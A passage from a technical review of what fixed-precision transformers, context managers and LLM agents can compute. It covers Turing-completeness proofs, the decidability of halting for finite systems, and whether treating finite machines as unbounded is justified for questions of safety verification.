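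Li and Cotterell also trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The best run scored 100 per cent on each of the five sets that the logic can describe, but only 52 to 90 per cent on the seven that it cannot. Recurrent networks scored 100 per cent on all twelve. The theory predicted every success and failure of the transformers, but rounding cannot explain the failures, because the transformers used 32-bit numbers and, as Li and Cotterell point out, the strings were short enough for attention to cover every position without any weight rounding to zero. Something else in the architecture or training must have stopped the transformers from learning rules that also hold for longer strings.

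### Why the rounding rule matters

Li and Cotterell's transformer rounds throughout, including inside attention, which divides one sum over all positions by another. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) kept both sums exact and rounded only the quotient. Their transformers recognise exactly the sets of strings that can be described by a temporal logic with counting, whose formulas can compare how often different things have been true so far.

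Counting is enough to check whether the brackets in a string match. The string must contain equally many left and right brackets, and, reading from left to right, the right brackets must never outnumber the left ones. No finite automaton can do this when the nesting depth is unlimited, but a small change in the rounding rule lets the transformer do it. This rule is also an idealisation, though, since no chip can keep exact sums of unlimited length.

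When a network rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the result. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with the numbers 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Adding 1 and 2²⁴ first gives 2²⁴, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, and adding −2²⁴ then gives 0. Adding 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Order also matters for the fixed-point sums in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), which round after each term.

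Rounding can also stop a running total from growing. In bfloat16, a running total of ones stops at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) uses this effect, and also proves that floating-point transformers can respond to the order of their inputs in cases where they would ignore it under exact arithmetic. The argument by Pérez and colleagues assumes that a transformer without positional encodings ignores order, so it does not strictly apply to floating-point arithmetic. A proof that does apply has to account for rounding at every step.

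### One model and arithmetic of any length

Qiao and colleagues gave such a proof for decoders, showing that no single fixed-precision transformer can correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with unlimited intermediate steps. Their transformer keeps q decimal places and treats anything above 10^q as infinite. It uses rotary positional encodings, a common scheme that rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position.

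The proof compares two long sums of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1, one of which has some extra copies of "+ 1":

1. The rounded angles take only finitely many values, so the positional encodings repeat after some number of positions, C. The longer sum has exactly C extra copies of "+ 1".
2. In each attention head, softmax computes an exponential for each token and divides it by the total. If the exponential rounds to 0 for all the extra tokens, they contribute nothing.
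3. Otherwise, some extra token has a positive value, which must be at least 10^(−q). In a long enough sum, more than 10^(2q) earlier tokens have the same value, so the total exceeds 10^q and counts as infinite. Dividing by it gives every token a weight of zero.
4. In both cases, the head's output is the same for both sums. This holds in every layer, so the model writes the same next token after both. The same reasoning applies to each later token, and the model ends up giving the same answer to two sums that have different answers.

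This works for any task in which repeating part of the input keeps producing new answers. It does not contradict proofs that constant-precision transformers are Turing-complete, because those proofs let the context window grow with the problem instead of keeping the whole system fixed.

More precision would not solve the problem completely. Qiao and colleagues also proved that, with exact arithmetic, changing any one token except the last in a text of length n changes the output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This bound shrinks towards zero as the text grows. If the right answer depends on that one token, the correct next token can score only slightly higher than a wrong one, and software that samples from the probabilities will often pick the wrong one. The result assumes that attention scores stay within fixed limits, so it does not cover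 the softmax proof by Jiang and colleagues, which multiplies the scores by log n.

It is therefore a mistake to infer from the Turing-completeness proofs that a particular fixed-precision model can run every program, at least for models of the kind that Qiao and colleagues describe. But some questions about a system may be undecidable even if it cannot run every program, so their theorem does not show that every question about such a model is decidable when its text can grow without limit.

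### Fewer bits in a larger model

Brösamle and Eckstein kept the precision low and let the network grow instead. Their network passes only the values −1, 0 and 1 from layer to layer. It writes positions in binary across many units, so squares 6 (110) and 7 (111) differ clearly in one unit. It finds the latest write to a square by binary search over successive layers. Softmax and rounding introduce small errors, but after each attention step a feed-forward network moves any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number.

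As a result, to simulate a Turing machine for up to t steps, the network's attention weights need only four bits for the fraction and a number of exponent bits that grows with log log t. But the network's depth and width must grow in proportion to log t, so a larger t eventually requires a different network. This makes the construction another scaling family. Brösamle and Eckstein calculated that bfloat16 would be precise enough for contexts of about 10³⁸ tokens. By contrast, 96 layers, the depth of OpenAI's GPT-3, are enough for only 65,536 tokens.

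In a second version, the model regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary alone. The size of the network then depends on how much memory the simulated machine uses, not on how many steps it takes. A test with Sudokus suggests that models can learn to work this way. The researchers trained a 12-layer model to imitate a standard search procedure on puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens to solve without summaries. With summaries, it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which would take one million to nine million tokens without them.

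### Why the limits may not show in practice

A limit that holds for inputs of unbounded length may have no effect at the lengths people use. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that a standard 16-bit format lets a transformer spread attention evenly over up to 2²⁶ tokens, or about 67 million, and that bfloat16 raises this to 2¹³⁴, or about 10⁴⁰. Both are well above typical context windows. This may explain why trained transformers in earlier studies could recognise strings of equally many a's, b's and c's in that order, a task that is impossible for unbounded lengths under fixed-precision theory. Li and Cotterell, whose transformers failed on the easier version with only a's and b's, suggest that their longer test strings may account for the difference.

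Judging by the bound in its proof, the theorem about arithmetic takes effect even later. With four decimal places, the positional encodings can take up to 62,830 positions to repeat, and the sum may then need about six trillion copies of "+ 1" for each layer of the network before the proof guarantees a failure. Real failures come much sooner. Qiao and colleagues gave GLM4.5-air, a current language model, 1,300 expressions with at most 30 operations each, and it got 352 wrong. These errors show that the model is unreliable at arithmetic, but they are not evidence that it has reached the theorem's limit.

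Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku experiments tested more directly whether precision matters. Six-layer models that wrote out the whole search without summaries did badly on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens. Switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit numbers made no real difference, but adding two layers brought accuracy close to 100 per cent. Precision therefore does not seem to have been the bottleneck, though this was only one task, and Brösamle and Eckstein caution that longer training might also have helped the smaller model.

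Very low precision can matter even at ordinary input lengths. Engineers often quantise models to save memory and time, storing or processing their numbers in as few as eight or four bits. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that a model using an 8-bit format can spread its attention evenly over only about 2,048 tokens. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) proves that, for every p, a one-layer softmax transformer can do a version of the string-equality task with p bits per number but not with p − 1. The strings are only about 2p bits long, so the limit applies to short inputs. The paper connects this result with earlier findings that quantisation reduces accuracy, including a drop from 84 to 80 per cent on a set of language tasks when engineers converted a model called BERT to 8-bit numbers. That connection is only suggestive, because BERT has many layers and the theorem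 covers one-layer transformers.

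## Context windows, outside memory and the fixed system

A language model with constant weights and fixed-precision numbers is not necessarily finite, because its text can still grow, as a Turing machine's tape can. What it can compute therefore depends on how much text it can read at once and on what the surrounding software does with the rest.

### One system or a series of models

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe a deployed model as a fixed system with three parts:

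- The transformer has constant weights, constant precision and a constant window of N tokens.
- The decoding rule picks the next token from the transformer's probabilities, for example the most probable one.
- The context manager stores the text, chooses which tokens to put in the window at each step, and updates the stored text when a new token arrives.

The same three parts must handle inputs of every length. Most proofs of Turing-completeness use no context manager, because they let each new token attend to the whole input and all earlier output. After t steps on an input of n tokens, this requires a window of n + t tokens. Once n + t exceeds the window size N, the proof needs another model with a longer window, so it applies to a scaling family.

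Cui and colleagues compare scaling families with Boolean circuits. A circuit is built from logic gates and has a fixed number of input wires, so a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers cannot accept 9-bit numbers. Savage proved in 1972 that if a Turing machine solves a yes-or-no problem in t(n) steps, then for each n some circuit with at most about t(n)² gates solves it for inputs of length n. Each of these circuits handles only one input length, so none of them is a universal computer.

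A series of circuits, one for each input length, can even solve an undecidable problem if nobody has to say how to find each circuit. Suppose we number all programs and represent program n by a row of n ones. There is then only one input of each length, so a circuit with a constant output can correctly answer whether program n halts. The transformer proofs are more informative because they include a recipe for building every model in the series. But the series adapts to longer inputs through that recipe, and a deployed model does not come with one.

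Of the fourteen works that Cui and colleagues list as scaling families, all need a growing window, and twelve also need growing or unlimited precision. One of the two exceptions is Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. For the proofs discussed here, the list gives these requirements, where s(n) is the number of tape squares that the simulated machine uses:

| Proof | Window | Precision |
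|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | n + t | exact arithmetic, no stated limit |
| Jiang and colleagues | n + t | exact arithmetic, no stated limit |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | n + t | grows with log(n + t) |
| Qiu and colleagues | n + t | grows with log(n + t) |
| Li and Wang | s(n) | constant |

Cui and colleagues credit a blog essay, Akhlaghpour's *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2024), with prompting their work. Akhlaghpour reviewed sixteen papers and judged that five wrongly claimed their model was Turing-complete and that eight presented Turing-complete models that differed from real transformers in critical ways.

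Akhlaghpour mixed up the two settings in the essay's first version, from April 2023, arguing that transformers cannot be Turing-complete because a finite-state machine can simulate any of them. Akhlaghpour withdrew this argument after two readers pointed out that the attention formula works for any number of tokens, so the architecture has no maximum window. The argument does hold for a fixed system, where N is a constant. The two works still differ on precision. Akhlaghpour regards switching to longer numbers as an implementation choice, like moving to a computer with more memory, while Cui and colleagues count the model with longer numbers as a different model.

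### A window that works like a queue

Li and Wang showed that transformers with a constant number of weights, each with a constant number of bits, and a window proportional to s(n) can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a number of tape squares proportional to s(n), as long as s(n) is at least the input length n. With a polynomial window, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, and with an unlimited window they can solve every computable problem.

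A transformer with a context window of s(n) tokens can compute no more than a Turing machine can in space proportional to s(n). The Turing machine can keep the latest s(n) tokens on its tape, work out the next token as the transformer would, and delete the oldest one.

To show that they can do this much, Li and Wang used the Post machine, which has a finite rule table and a queue instead of a tape. It reads and removes symbols at the front and adds symbols at the back. It can store a Turing machine's tape as a ring, with the head's square at the front of the queue. If the tape holds a, b, c, d and the head is on b, the queue is b, c, d, a. To write x in place of b and move right, the machine removes b and adds x at the back, which gives c, d, a, x. Moving left again is slower because the queue turns only one way, so the machine has to move c, d and a to the back before x returns to the front.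 With s squares, a left move takes about s steps, so the number of tokens needed to simulate t steps of the Turing machine is at most proportional to t × s.

A sliding context window is already a queue, since each new token enters at one end and the oldest drops out at the other. In Li and Wang's construction, each token records a symbol and the machine's state. The transformer's single layer has one attention head, which fetches the oldest token in the window. The newest token supplies the state, and the feed-forward network applies the rule table.

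Constant precision is enough because the head never has to compare positions closely. The positional encoding gives the oldest token the value 2, the newest the value 1 and all others 0, and hard attention picks the highest. When the window gets longer, the value 2 has to move to the new oldest position, but every other parameter stays the same. This change is much smaller than in other scaling families, but models with windows of one million and two million tokens are still different models.

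The result also makes the required window length depend on how much memory the machine uses rather than how many steps it takes, and the memory can be far smaller. For example, a machine can test whether a logical formula with n variables can be true by trying all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. This may take exponentially many steps, but the machine only has to remember the formula and the combination it is trying. A proof that keeps every step in the window would need exponentially many tokens for this search.

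### Halting with a constant window

A context window of fixed size can hold only finitely many different texts, so a model that reads nothing else is a finite automaton. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) states this for every deterministic language model that reads strings of bounded length.

Halting is decidable for such a model. Suppose a deterministic system has K possible states. If it runs for K steps without halting, it has been in K + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so at least one state has occurred twice. Because each state determines the next, the system will repeat the steps between those two occurrences forever. Running it for K steps therefore shows whether it will ever halt. The same run shows whether it will ever write a particular token.

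For a language model, K is very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of one million, each of the 10⁶ positions can hold any of 10⁵ tokens. The number of full windows is

(10⁵)^(10⁶) = 10^5,000,000

which is a 1 followed by five million zeros. Texts that do not fill the window add only about 0.001 per cent to this. Storing one such text takes about 17 million bits, or two megabytes, so even a very small memory has more states than any computer could visit. Whether one may fairly treat so large a number as infinite is a separate question.

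The bound is a worst case, and a loop may appear much sooner. A model that always picks the most probable token sometimes gets stuck repeating one sentence. If the repetitions fill the window, a state recurs soon after, perhaps a little over a million tokens into the run.

The count also assumes that the software drops the oldest token when the window is full and lets the model continue generating. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) note in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that, in practice, generation usually ends at a stop symbol or at a maximum length. With a maximum length, the model always halts. Some software also reuses vectors that it computed while older tokens were still in the window. These vectors can carry information from text that has since left the window, in which case they are also part of the state. A limited number of vectors at fixed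 precision can take only finitely many values, so K is larger but still finite.

### What random sampling changes

Most chat products choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value. The generator's internal state counts as part of the system's state. A generator with 128 bits of state multiplies K by about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the argument still holds.

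If the system uses truly random numbers, a repeated state no longer proves that the system is in a loop, because it may continue differently the second time. But the system still has finitely many states, with known probabilities of moving between them. An algorithm can follow the possible transitions to determine whether the system can ever halt, and can compute the probability that it does by solving a finite set of linear equations.

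If the system can halt from every state it can reach, it halts with probability 1. Let p be the smallest chance, over all these states, of halting within K steps. The chance that the system is still running after m × K steps is at most (1 − p)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a positive probability, including the stop symbol, so a model that samples from these probabilities always halts eventually. It can also write any text, however harmful, with some tiny probability. The useful question is therefore how probable a text is, since the answer to whether the model could ever write it is always yes. Rounding very small probabilities to zero, or discarding unlikely tokens before sampling, makes the yes-or-no question meaningful again.

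### Summaries

Users of language models often have more text than fits in the window, so the context manager has to handle the excess. Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI have a command that replaces earlier text with a shorter summary.

Cui and colleagues analysed a simple version of this method. The context manager loads the input until the window is nearly full, then adds a special token that prompts the model to write a summary. The summary replaces the text it covers, and the manager continues with the rest of the input. This system can process an input of any length, but a Turing machine with constant working memory can simulate it. The system is therefore no more powerful than a finite automaton, even if it may choose among several next tokens.

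For example, no such system can check for every length whether an input consists of some string x, a separator and then x again. There are infinitely many possible strings before the separator, but the window has only finitely many states, so two different strings, x and y, must leave the system in the same state. It then gives the same answer to "x, separator, x" as to "y, separator, x", and one of the two answers is wrong. For similar reasons, no such system can recognise palindromes or check sums of binary numbers at every length. With a large window, the inputs on which the system must fail may be far longer than anything a user would enter.

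This limit does not apply to Brösamle and Eckstein's summarising models, because those form a scaling family.

### Appending to the end of the input

The context manager can instead treat the whole text as a queue. The window starts at the beginning of the input. When the model writes a token, the manager adds it to the end of the text, behind input that the model has not yet read. It then removes the first token of the text and moves the window forward by one. The text keeps its original length, and the model returns to each part of it repeatedly.

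A fixed transformer with this context manager can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in space proportional to the length of the input. Schuurmans and colleagues proved the main part of this result by showing that simple rules that read two neighbouring tokens and write one are enough. Cui and colleagues then showed that a one-layer transformer can carry out any such rules with ordinary softmax attention and constant precision. A system with a two-token window and this context manager is therefore far more powerful than one with a million-token window and summaries, at least when inputs can be arbitrarily long.

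On any given input, one can still determine whether such a system halts. With a vocabulary of v tokens, there are at most vⁿ texts of n tokens, so the system either halts within vⁿ steps or never halts. Questions about all inputs together are harder because inputs can be arbitrarily long. No algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether some input makes it write a particular token.

The text in this system never gets longer than the input. Schuurmans and colleagues removed this limit by letting the model write two tokens in some steps, which makes the system Turing-complete. Their construction needs the second token only when the simulated machine's head reaches the end of the text, where the token becomes a new blank square.

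Schuurmans and colleagues then tested the construction on a real model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They translated a small universal Turing machine, with 15 states and two symbols, into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. They wrote one system prompt for the model and had the software always pick the most probable token. The model applied all 2,027 rules correctly. Since the model is deterministic under these conditions and every step uses one of these rules, these checks cover every step of every computation.

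The simulation is extremely slow. Moving the head's mark one place to the right in a text of n tokens takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps, or 980,201 for a text of 100 tokens. The decoding procedure is also unusual, because the model was trained to predict the token that follows its window, but here its output goes to the end of a much longer text. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini's weights can serve as the rule table of a universal machine if someone builds the rest of the machine around them.

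### Reading and writing an outside memory

Schuurmans had earlier given a language model a separate memory, a table of names and values that can have any number of entries. The model was Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and it simulated the same 15-state universal machine. The memory held the machine's tape, the position of its head and one prompt for each state. Each step of the machine went as follows:

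1. The software fetched the prompt for the current state and inserted the symbol under the head.
2. The model completed the prompt with a line that gave the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
3. Simple pattern-matching code made these changes in the memory.

The machine has 30 combinations of state and symbol, but in one state it does the same thing for both symbols, so only 29 prompts had to be checked. The model completed all of them correctly, but Schuurmans reports that its behaviour was brittle. Some other models failed, and this one could not reliably handle "if … then … else" instructions, so the prompts use only "if … then".

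Schuurmans kept the pattern-matching code too weak to be universal by itself, so that the result would not depend on it. But the model does little either, since a 29-row table could replace it, just as a finite rule table is enough for any Turing machine. The system would still be universal because its memory is unlimited. Cui and colleagues point out that if the context manager can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model is. We therefore can't infer anything about the model's weights from the fact that such a system is Turing-complete.

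The power of a system with fixed weights, precision and window thus varies with the software around it:

| What the software does | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Stops at a maximum length | Finitely many cases |
| Drops the oldest token or summarises | At most what a finite automaton can |
| Appends one token per step to the end of the input | Whatever a Turing machine can in linear space |
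| Appends one or two tokens per step | Whatever a Turing machine can |
| Reads and writes an unlimited memory | Whatever a Turing machine can |
| Runs arbitrary programs with unlimited memory | Whatever a Turing machine can, with any model |

### Agents

An agent is a language model that software calls repeatedly, with access to tools and stored notes, until a task is finished. Qiao and colleagues proved that a single fixed-precision transformer cannot do arithmetic at every length. They also proved that agents can be Turing-complete.

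Their agent works in a loop. A transformer reads the memory and decides whether to continue. If so, a tool passes the relevant part of the memory to another transformer, which carries out one step, and another tool writes the result back. For every Turing machine, there is an agent of this kind that gives the same outputs. The tools are the same for all Turing machines and run in linear time. The transformers' precision depends on how many states the machine has but not on the length of the input, so one agent handles inputs of every length. A single transformer can also do both jobs if the prompt specifies which one.

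Only the memory grows, and it needs space proportional to the length of the input plus the number of steps, with a small addition for the machine's states. If the memory were limited, this agent too would be a finite automaton.

Qiao and colleagues also ran their arithmetic test with agents. At each step, the model picked the next operation, worked it out and stored the shortened expression, until one number remained. With GLM4.5-air, errors fell from 352 to 216. On the longest expressions, with 30 operations, accuracy was 35 percentage points higher than with a single call. For two smaller models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the gains at this length were 23 and 18 points. On short expressions, the agents sometimes did no better than a single call, or did worse, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

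These gains are in reliability, since a finite table could in principle have answered every expression in the test. The theorem also assumes a transformer that carries out every step perfectly, however many there are, whereas the agent made errors. In 90 cases, GLM4.5-air either reached the generation limit or gave an answer in the wrong format, and in the other 126 it chose the wrong operation or miscalculated.

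### Limits on storage and running time

No real agent has unlimited memory. A one-terabyte disk holds eight trillion bits, so it has about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion possible states. The pigeonhole argument applies to the model, the software and the disk together, as long as they are deterministic and receive no outside input.

Many agents receive new input while they run, such as web pages and messages. A repeated state then does not prove a loop, since the next input may be different. An agent with a fixed amount of memory is still a finite automaton, but its input has no fixed end. Because the number of states is finite, an algorithm could still in principle find every state that some sequence of inputs would lead to.

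Limits on running time are often much tighter than limits on storage. An agent that may run for one day at 100 tokens per second writes at most 8.64 million tokens. It must halt, and if it is deterministic and receives no outside input during the run, running it for a day is enough to observe everything it will do on a given task. Testing every possible task would require a separate run for each prompt, and a window of one million tokens allows about 10^5,000,000 prompts.

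## Treating a finite machine as an unbounded one

A language model that runs with limited storage has finitely many states. In principle an algorithm can determine whether it will halt or write a given token, so the undecidability theorems do not apply to it. The obvious objection is that this reply proves too much. *Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* (2025) grants that a finite window makes each token of a GPT model depend on a bounded number of earlier tokens. But by the same logic, it continues, people would be finite-state machines, because the molecules in a brain can occupy only finitely many combinations of positions. Laptops have finite memories too, yet computer scientists routinely reason about them as Turing machines. In full, the objection runs:

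1. The finiteness reply relies only on the fact that the model has finitely many states.
2. Laptops and brains also have finitely many states.
3. Computer scientists are right to reason about laptops as if they were Turing machines.
4. So having finitely many states is no reason to exempt a language model from such reasoning, including the undecidability theorems.

The description of the finiteness reply is accurate, and the claim about laptops and brains is close enough to true. The claim about computer scientists is the weak one, because it is true of only some kinds of reasoning.

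### Laptops and brains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* applies a looser standard to ordinary computers than to neural networks. It calls modern computers universal, in the sense that they can compute whatever an algorithm can for as long as they have time and memory. It adds that, strictly speaking, a universal machine has unbounded memory, while engineers can extend a computer's memory only so far. Among the kinds of neural network in practical use, it treats recurrent networks with finitely many units as finite automata, and only those with unbounded tapes or unboundedly many units as equivalent to Turing machines. But a laptop also has finitely many parts, and one with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold only 128 billion bits, whatever program it runs.

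Philosophers of computation have mostly asked whether physical machines could do more than a Turing machine, and less often whether they do less. Robin Gandy listed four idealised physical principles and proved that any machine obeying them is equivalent to some Turing machine. In *Physical computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2007) ask whether those principles cover every ideal physical computer. Either way, Gandy's theorem sets only an upper limit on what the machines it covers can compute. A finite automaton is also equivalent to some Turing machine, one that never leaves a fixed stretch of tape, so the theorem does not show that a laptop is universal.

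Gualtiero Piccinini's conditions for physical computation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, require, among other things, that people can build the system and that it does not break down before it finishes. The entry uses them to set aside the accelerating Turing machine, which would perform each step in half the time of the previous one and so complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Nobody has shown how to build such a machine. But nobody can build an endless tape either, so applying the conditions consistently means that no physical computer is universal in the strict sense.

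For brains, the argument from molecules relies on the physical assumption that positions in space take finitely many distinguishable values. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, avoids this assumption by considering only what people say. Suppose that no conversation exceeds 10²⁰ bits. A table could then list every possible conversation so far, together with the person's next reply. The table would not fit into the observable universe, but it is finite, so a finite automaton could in principle reproduce everything the person would say. Aaronson concludes that computability theory cannot show that computers will never pass for human in conversation. Anyone who believes they never will has to argue about the resources a computer would need, and so does anyone who believes that nobody can verify a finite system.

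### Why programmers ignore the memory limit

The best defence of the idealisation is that the same program works on computers of every size. Noosphere89 (2025), in *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, quotes and endorses an essay that makes this case. According to the essay, a Turing machine needs "unbounded" memory only in the sense that its description sets no limit, though physics may. A short program can count as high as the available memory allows. A finite automaton needs a separate state for every number it can count to, so counting further requires designing another automaton. The essay also points out that finite automata are themselves idealisations, since they never run out of energy and every real device eventually does.

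In the comments, jbash replied that real machines have limits built into their design. A program for the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, cannot use more than 64 kilobytes. β-redex asked why Turing machines are such useful models if nobody can build one, and suggested that most real problems fit comfortably in memory and that the exceptions are easy to predict. Noosphere89 conceded that if the number of available atoms is limited, one could in principle redescribe a computer as a finite automaton, but objected that its software would then work only up to a fixed limit.

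Much of this dispute disappears if we separate the program's text from the machine that runs it. Take a program that tries the whole numbers in turn and stops at the first counterexample to some conjecture. Given as much memory as it needs, the program will eventually stop if and only if the conjecture is false. Whether it will find a counterexample on a particular 16-gigabyte laptop is a different question, which a finite but enormous computation would answer. A developer who writes software for all present and future computers has good reason to ask about the text, and such questions can be undecidable, but someone who wants to know what one machine will do is asking about the machine.

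Poggio and Gabrieli Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, apply the idealisation to language models. They compare attention to a searchable memory and the feed-forward network to a processor, and conclude that such architectures can solve any problem a standard computer can, "given enough time and memory". A laptop can run the same programs after its memory is expanded, but more memory for a language model on its own means a longer context window, and the same weights may not work there. Qiao and colleagues' theorem about arithmetic shows that, for some tasks, no fixed-precision transformer of the kind they study works at every length. The comparison with a laptop is fairer for an agent with external memory, because its owner can add a disk without changing the model or the software.

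### Impossibility at infinity

When computer scientists treat a laptop as a Turing machine, they mostly derive positive results. If a program gives the right answer on every input when memory is unlimited, it also gives the right answer on a laptop for every input the laptop has enough memory to process.

The undecidability of the halting problem does not carry over in this way. The theorem shows that any proposed algorithm fails on some program, but that program may need more memory than any laptop has. If a deterministic machine has finite memory and receives no outside input, running it for as many steps as it has possible states shows whether it halts. This works whether the machine has 10 bits of memory or 128 billion. The number of steps grows with the memory, but the problem becomes undecidable only when memory is unlimited.

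Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, shows how much an undecidability theorem can leave open. Church and Turing had proved that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof. Gödel asked instead whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This is decidable, because a computer can check every string up to that length. There are about 2ⁿ of them, so with n = 1,000 the universe would decay long before the search ended. But Gödel saw that a much faster method might exist. If it took a number of steps proportional to n or n², he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, despite the undecidability theorem. Whether any polynomial-time method exists is the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

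Aaronson therefore considers the distinction between finite and infinite too coarse for most purposes, and prefers the one between polynomial and exponential growth. Theorems about growth rates are idealisations too. No polynomial-time algorithm can play perfect chess on an n × n board, but on the ordinary 8 × 8 board perfect play takes perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant, so the theorem by itself does not rule out a shortcut. Aaronson answers that such theorems have rarely turned out to be irrelevant in practice, and that anyone who rejects the best approximate theory of a subject should explain why. This is reasonable, and for halting the explanation is that a deterministic machine with finitely many states must either halt or repeat itself, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to expect 8 × 8 chess to be easy.

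### From infinitely many states to very many

Kang and Kim (2026) consider finiteness explicitly in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*. They call a program safe if it never causes a violation, for any input and any number of steps. A single violation proves that a program is unsafe, but no finite list of passed tests can prove that it is safe when there are infinitely many cases. They prove, under mild assumptions, that no algorithm can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

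Kang and Kim then grant that this undecidability does not strictly apply to a real machine. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and checking every state it can reach would prove it safe. But real machines have billions of bits, so nobody can finish the check. Kang and Kim argue that, for the person defending the system, the states left untested are "practically no different from infinitely many". They therefore still treat the safety of a real system as something no list of tests can settle.

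This step replaces a theorem that rules out every algorithm with a claim about how much computation one method needs, that of visiting the states one by one. Kang and Kim themselves describe another method, which uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and excludes a violation. Suppose a 1,000-bit counter starts at 0, adds 2 at each step and returns to 0 after its highest even value, and that an odd value would be a violation. The counter starts even, and both adding 2 and returning to 0 keep it even. This short proof covers every step, although no computer could check all of the counter's roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values.

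Even a proved lower bound may cover only certain methods. Aaronson gives the example of a logical formula stating that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. A person can see that this is impossible because there are more pigeons than holes. Standard programs for such formulas instead try one arrangement after another, and researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponentially many steps to rule out every arrangement.

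Kang and Kim advise engineers not to mistake passed tests for a proof, and to design systems so that their safety can be proved. This advice holds despite this criticism, but it does not need Turing's theorem. A lock with a ten-digit code has only ten billion combinations, but if someone tries a million of them and all fail, one of the others may still open it.

Another of their results does depend on unlimited memory. They prove that any testing procedure with a computable limit on the number of tests will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs. They acknowledge that this does not follow when there is a known computable bound on how far one has to search. For a machine with a known amount of memory, the number of states provides such a bound. Showing that no method can verify large finite machines with a reasonable amount of computation requires a separate proof for a specified class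 of machines and properties. Complexity theorists have such proofs for some classes.

### A test for the idealisation

An unbounded model is a fair substitute for a finite machine if its conclusion also holds, at least approximately, for large finite machines, and if one can state how the approximation changes with size. A conclusion that follows only in the infinite case fails this test. Because the test applies to each conclusion separately, it may be fair to treat a laptop as a Turing machine for one purpose and not for another.

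Merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, passes easily. In the unbounded model, it sorts every list correctly and needs at most about n log₂ n comparisons for n items. A 16-gigabyte laptop can sort about a billion eight-byte numbers this way, with room for a second copy of the list, and doubling the memory doubles the limit. Sorting a million numbers takes at most 20 million comparisons. Impossibility theorems can also pass. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million for a million numbers. This bound holds for each n separately, so it does not require infinitely many lists.

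Whether we can treat an eight-digit pocket calculator as an unbounded machine depends on the question. If we treat it as a device that adds whole numbers of any size, we predict its answers correctly up to 99,999,999, and each extra digit makes that range ten times larger. But undecidability doesn't carry over to the calculator. No algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. If each unknown must fit on the display, as a whole number from 0 to 99,999,999, a computer can try every combination. With two unknowns there are 10¹⁶ combinations, which take about four months to check at a billion per second. With nine there are 10⁷², too many to check in practice, but the question is still decidable. Adding digits to the display makes the search longer, but the question remains decidable however many we add.

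A language model can carry out long computations with some hand-built weights. In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, for example, the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. A laptop behaves like an unbounded machine until its memory runs out because it hardly ever miscalculates before then. But the trained model GLM4.5-air made many mistakes even on short arithmetic expressions, so it stops behaving like an unbounded machine long before its context window is full. By Piccinini's standard, it is not reliable enough for us to predict what it will do by treating it as one.

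The claim that no algorithm can determine whether a model will ever write a certain token fails the test if the model's weights, precision, window and outside memory are all fixed, because at every finite size an algorithm can find the answer by exploring the reachable states. The claim that verification becomes infeasible as the window grows could pass, but only with a proof of how fast the required computation must grow for any verification method.

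## What the theorems quantify over: programs, inputs and steps

Besides unlimited memory, an undecidability theorem needs an infinite set of questions. Someone who asks whether an algorithm can tell if an AI system will write the launch code may mean any of four things:

| Question | What varies | Can it be undecidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Given any program and any input, does the program write the code? | Program and input | Yes |
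| Given any input, does this one program write the code? | Input | Yes, for some programs |
| Does this one program write the code on at least one input? | Nothing | No |
| Does this one program write the code on this one input? | Nothing | No |

Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a single algorithm that works for every program. Kang and Kim warn against reading more into such results. Their theorem implies that no procedure sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but someone may still be able to prove a particular program safe. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though no algorithm can determine for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof.

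### One program and many inputs

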